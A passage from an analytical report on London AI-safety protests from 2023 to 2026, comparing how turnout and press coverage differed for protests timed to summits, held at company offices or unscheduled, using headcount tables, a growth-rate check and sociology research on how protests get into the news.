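| Summit-timed | Parliament Square, 9 February 2025 (Paris) | About 20 (Valentine Jones) | Valentine Jones |
| Vote-timed (nearest case) | European Parliament, Brussels, 23 February 2026 | About 100 (PauseAI) | None |
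| Office | Google DeepMind, May 2023 | 2 (Foot) | None from the time |
| Office | Google DeepMind, 30 June 2025 | About 60 (Shu) | Islington Tribune |
| Office | King's Cross, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at the peak (Transformer) | MIT Technology Review, The Independent, The Wall Street Journal (Miller); the Spectator (Evans) and others |
| Unscheduled | Downing Street, 15 September 2026 | No headcount | Foot, IBTimes UK |
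| Unscheduled | Downing Street, 21 November 2026 | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) to about 1,000 (Mills) | Anadolu Ajansı, CiudadCCS |
| Unscheduled | Downing Street, 5 December 2026 | Hundreds (Mills) | Socialist Worker |

The table omits the protests around Bletchley, for which nobody published a headcount, and all those in San Francisco, including the July 2026 march that Sloan joined. "None" in the last column means only that no report is known, and a short item in a local paper or on the radio is easy to miss. The press column covers only the first couple of days for the December march. It also counts a long feature the same as a single paragraph.

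The headcounts come from different kinds of sources. PauseAI's figure of 10 for November 2024 comes from a sign-up page, which can overstate or understate attendance. The page for the June 2025 protest listed 128 people, about twice the number Shu reported. For the February 2026 march, 92 people had registered with PauseAI by early February, and about 300 marched.

The summit-timed protests had the lowest turnout by a wide margin. None of them drew more than about 20 people in London, while two of the office protests drew 60 and 300. But the three kinds of protest also took place in different periods. The summit-timed protests with known crowds all took place by February 2025, the larger office protests came over the next year, and the unscheduled ones came last. London had no summit-timed protest with a known crowd in 2026, when the movement was at its largest. Miller, quoted by Foot, says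 that only he and Alistair Stewart turned up to the one very early office protest.

The February 2026 protests in Brussels and London make a better comparison because they were only five days apart, so general growth in the movement cannot explain the differences between them. About three times as many people joined the London march past company offices as the protest outside the European Parliament in Brussels, and many more news outlets covered the march.

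The comparison still favours offices less clearly than it seems to. The Brussels protest lasted an hour on a Monday, while the London march was on a Saturday, when more people are free. Much of the Brussels crowd was probably already in town for the training weekend, where PauseAI had planned a placard-making workshop. Two organisations recruited for the London march. If half the marchers came for PauseAI, as Miller believes, the group's own turnout was about 150 in London, compared with 100 in Brussels. A commenter on the first-time protester's post estimated that there were three Pull the Plug supporters for every PauseAI supporter, which would put PauseAI's London turnout at 75, lower than in Brussels.

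The Brussels protest also did not coincide with a vote, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect of timing. It can help show whether a legislature is a better place to protest than an office.

### How much was ordinary growth?

Miller wrote in June 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling "approximately every 7 months", and called the growth very roughly exponential. If that is right, a crowd of N people would grow to about N × 2^(t/7) after t months, which gives an estimate of the turnout at a later protest from growth alone.

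Under the rule, a turnout of 300 on 28 February 2026 would grow to about 710 by 21 November, nearly nine months later. If 1,000 people marched in November, that growth would account for nearly 60 per cent of the increase of 700. If the true figure was 700, it would account for the whole increase. That leaves no more than about 40 per cent of the increase for the choice of Downing Street or the alarm in September to explain.

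The rule is much less accurate for the previous year. It predicts growth from the 20 people who protested before the Paris summit in February 2025 to about 70 a year later, but 300 came. Attendance would have had to double about every three months to reach that number.

The next table applies the same rule to other starting points. The last row includes only the half of the February 2026 march that Miller credits to PauseAI.

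| Starting crowd | Later protest | Rule predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in May 2023 | February 2026 | About 54 | About 300 |
| 20 in May 2024 | February 2026 | About 170 | About 300 |
| 20 in February 2025 | February 2026 | About 70 | About 300 |
| 60 in June 2025 | February 2026 | About 130 | About 300 |
| 300 in February 2026 | November 2026 | About 710 | Hundreds to about 1,000 |
| 150 in February 2026 | November 2026 | About 360 | Hundreds to about 1,000 |

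All four predictions for February 2026 are too low. The closest starts from May 2024, and it fits well if only PauseAI's half of the marchers is counted, since 170 is close to 150. But counting that way lowers the prediction for November to about 360, so a crowd of 1,000 would need further explanation, such as the surge in recruitment after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Growth therefore explains either February or November fairly well, depending on how many of the February marchers are credited to PauseAI, but it doesn't explain both well.

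The commenter who challenged Miller's hopes for a million-person march also challenged his growth claim. Miller accepted that the criticisms were basically valid and said he had not meant seven months as a precise figure. He thought his chart still showed that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. He agreed it was fair to say that the attendance figure of 300 overstated the trend, because two organisations had shared the march, but noted that sign-ups for PauseAI alone had risen similarly. He also called the figure "highly uncertain" because the crowd was by then too large for anyone to see all at once.

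A doubling time based on so few protests can change a lot when one number changes. Miller regards the February 2025 protest as an anomaly because he was too busy to organise it properly. Leaving it out makes the growth look smoother, but also removes one of only three summit-timed protests in London with a known crowd size. At the estimated doubling time, the crowd of 20 in May 2024 would have grown to nearly 50 by February 2025. It had not grown at all, even though a summit was a day away and PauseAI had listed protests in 18 cities.

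PauseAI UK has found that pairing protests with conferences or talks helps turnout more than timing them to official dates. Miller writes that it is much easier to get people to sign up for a conference or a talk than for a protest, so the group plans the two together and asks people who register for one to come to the other. About 60 volunteers attended its training conference in June 2025, and about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind that month. These were not necessarily the same people, but the conference could account for most of the protesters. The Brussels demonstration followed the same pattern. Unlike an official date, a conference gives people somewhere to meet beforehand and others to walk over with.

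The choice of partners probably mattered more than either in 2026. Extinction Rebellion has spent years organising marches in London, and Pull the Plug could draw on that experience through Lurken. In February, a Transformer reporter met illustrators, a musician and environmental campaigners who might never have joined a protest about extinction alone. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that supported the march, coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around Britain that weekend. These might have kept some people away from King's Cross or brought the issue to others' attention.

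The marches' location is another reason for caution. According to Miller, PauseAI has more members in London than in any other city, and London's AI protests have consistently been the largest in the world. Coalition marches there, where PauseAI is strongest and has help from other groups, don't show what would happen if its chapter in Geneva or New Delhi held an office protest.

The protests differed in so many ways that only a very large effect of timing would be detectable. The first-time protester's range for the February crowd was 200 to 500, so the high end is two and a half times the low end. The existing headcounts could not show whether a summit had raised turnout by half.

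### What gets a protest into the news

The data on press coverage are much better, because police and permit records list protests that no newspaper reported. In a 1996 paper, the sociologists John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith used such records to list demonstrations in Washington, DC, in 1982 and 1991. They then looked for each one in The New York Times, The Washington Post and the evening news on three national television networks.

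Only about 13 per cent of the demonstrations in 1982 and 7 per cent of those in 1991 appeared in any of the five outlets. The two strongest predictors of coverage were a protest's size and whether its issue was already getting a lot of media attention, which rises and falls in cycles. Small protests on neglected subjects were very unlikely to be covered.

The Washington study supports protesting while the media are interested, and an official calendar is only one way to guess when that will be. The finding helps both the case for official dates and the case for waiting until the public is alarmed. A summit can put AI in the news, but so can a resignation, a hacked company or a new model. In September 2026 PauseAI UK gathered outside Downing Street when no summit was near, and Miller told Foot that the subject was "all over the news".

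In a study published in 2000, Pamela Oliver and Gregory Maney directly tested whether the legislative calendar affected press coverage of public events in Madison, Wisconsin, where the state legislature meets. They used police records to list the city's public events over several years in the 1990s, including protests and gentler events with a message, such as ceremonies and information stalls. They then checked which of these the city's two daily newspapers had reported.

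Oliver and Maney found that newspapers gave the most coverage to protests about issues before the legislature. But among protests on the same type of issue, those held while the legislature was in session received less coverage. Events with a message that were not protests received more coverage during sessions. Protests probably receive less because political reporters already have plenty of stories from the legislature, which leaves less room for a demonstration outside.

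Campaigners therefore have separate decisions to make about subject and date. A demonstration about a particular AI bill should interest the press more than one about AI in general, but holding it on a busy day in the legislature could reduce that advantage. The finding covers whole legislative sessions in one American city, so it doesn't show whether the day of a famous vote is a good or bad time to protest. It is evidence against assuming that reporters will notice a protest just because they are in the building.

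Oliver and Maney also found that protests got more coverage when they were large or involved conflict, police, counter-demonstrators or amplified sound. Annual events and those tied to holidays got less. AI safety marches have mostly been peaceful and agreed in advance with police, so they lack several of the features linked to more coverage, though the February marchers did have loudspeakers on a cycle rickshaw. The finding on annual events suggests that groups planning to protest at every summit may get less coverage if editors come to see the demonstrations as routine.

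Research on climate change shows that large international summits can draw press attention to their subject. For a 2014 paper, Mike Schäfer, Ana Ivanova and Andreas Schmidt followed coverage of climate change in Australian, German and Indian newspapers from 1996 to 2010. They tested whether coverage rose with the weather, political events or the activities of campaign groups. International summits and the efforts of international campaign groups were important in all three countries, while the weather mattered much less.

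Schäfer and his colleagues found that summits increase press attention to climate change, but they did not measure attention to the protesters. The extra articles could all be about ministers. Protesters benefit only if some of that coverage goes to them.

### Does a summit help protesters or crowd them out?

The strongest example of a summit helping a protest get press coverage is from May 2024, when TIME covered a London protest of about 20 people before the Seoul summit. No protest of that size outside a company's London office is known to have received comparable coverage. Three times as many people protested outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, but the coverage came from a neighbourhood newspaper. TIME wrote about Google's conduct two months later, but the news it reported was a letter from 60 politicians.

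The launch of GPT-4o that day and the novelty of an international protest may also have helped. The advantage did not last. A similar number of people protested in London before the Paris summit, but the only known British coverage was a report by Valentine Jones. The protest timed to the San Francisco meeting has no known British coverage, perhaps because a gathering of technical bodies did not make AI much more newsworthy in Britain, or because ten people on a Thursday afternoon were too few to interest the press.

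According to the crowding-out argument, protesters should get better coverage shortly before a summit than during it. A week ahead, editors know the summit is coming but have no speeches or declarations to report. Once leaders arrive, they compete with the protesters for coverage. The few AI cases fit this. TIME and DailyAI covered the Seoul protests eight days before the summit opened, and both put the demand for a halt in the headline. At Bletchley, PauseAI protested on the first day, and Rowley mentioned the protesters and quoted one of their slogans, but wrote much less about what they wanted governments to do.

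This comparison is too small to establish a pattern, and the 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen complicate it. Protests there by tens of thousands of people received heavy coverage during the summit itself. A very large protest may gain coverage from being close to a summit that offers little to film, while a small one gets only a brief mention in stories about the summit.

Reporters can cover a protest without covering its demands. In a 2001 follow-up to the Washington study, Smith, McCarthy and other colleagues examined how reporters described the demonstrations they did cover. They found that the reports tended to concentrate on the event itself and say little about the issue behind it.

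The February march had the same difficulty, even though it had no summit to compete with. PauseAI's one precise demand was that chief executives say they would pause if everybody else did, and neither Transformer nor Evans mentioned it. Transformer wrote mainly about the variety of people in the coalition and reported Pull the Plug's demand for legally binding citizens' assemblies. Evans quoted the chant "It's not too late to regulate" and complained that a speaker who wanted binding rules had not explained how anyone would enforce them. MLex reported the coalition's demands more fully, but these were addressed to the British government, and its summary does not include the request to chief executives.

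The reporters described what they had heard. The first-time protester supported the demand but thought "the sensible stuff got overshadowed" by general complaints about technology companies, and did not want to add to a crowd that journalists would describe in those terms. Partners who bring more people also bring their own speakers, so a larger coalition can raise turnout and coverage while making any one demand harder to hear.

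The later marches had simpler messages, and press reports conveyed more of them. Anadolu Ajansı reported in its headline that hundreds of protesters wanted tougher rules. IBTimes UK put the extinction warning in the headline of its September report and described the protest as a call for stronger safeguards. In *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a Telugu-language report on an Indian news site, Kumar (2026) wrote that the December marchers feared for jobs and expected AI to deepen inequality. All three protests took place or ended outside Downing Street, where it is plain that the protesters want something from the government. This is less obvious at a protest outside Meta's office, so a reporter there has to ask.
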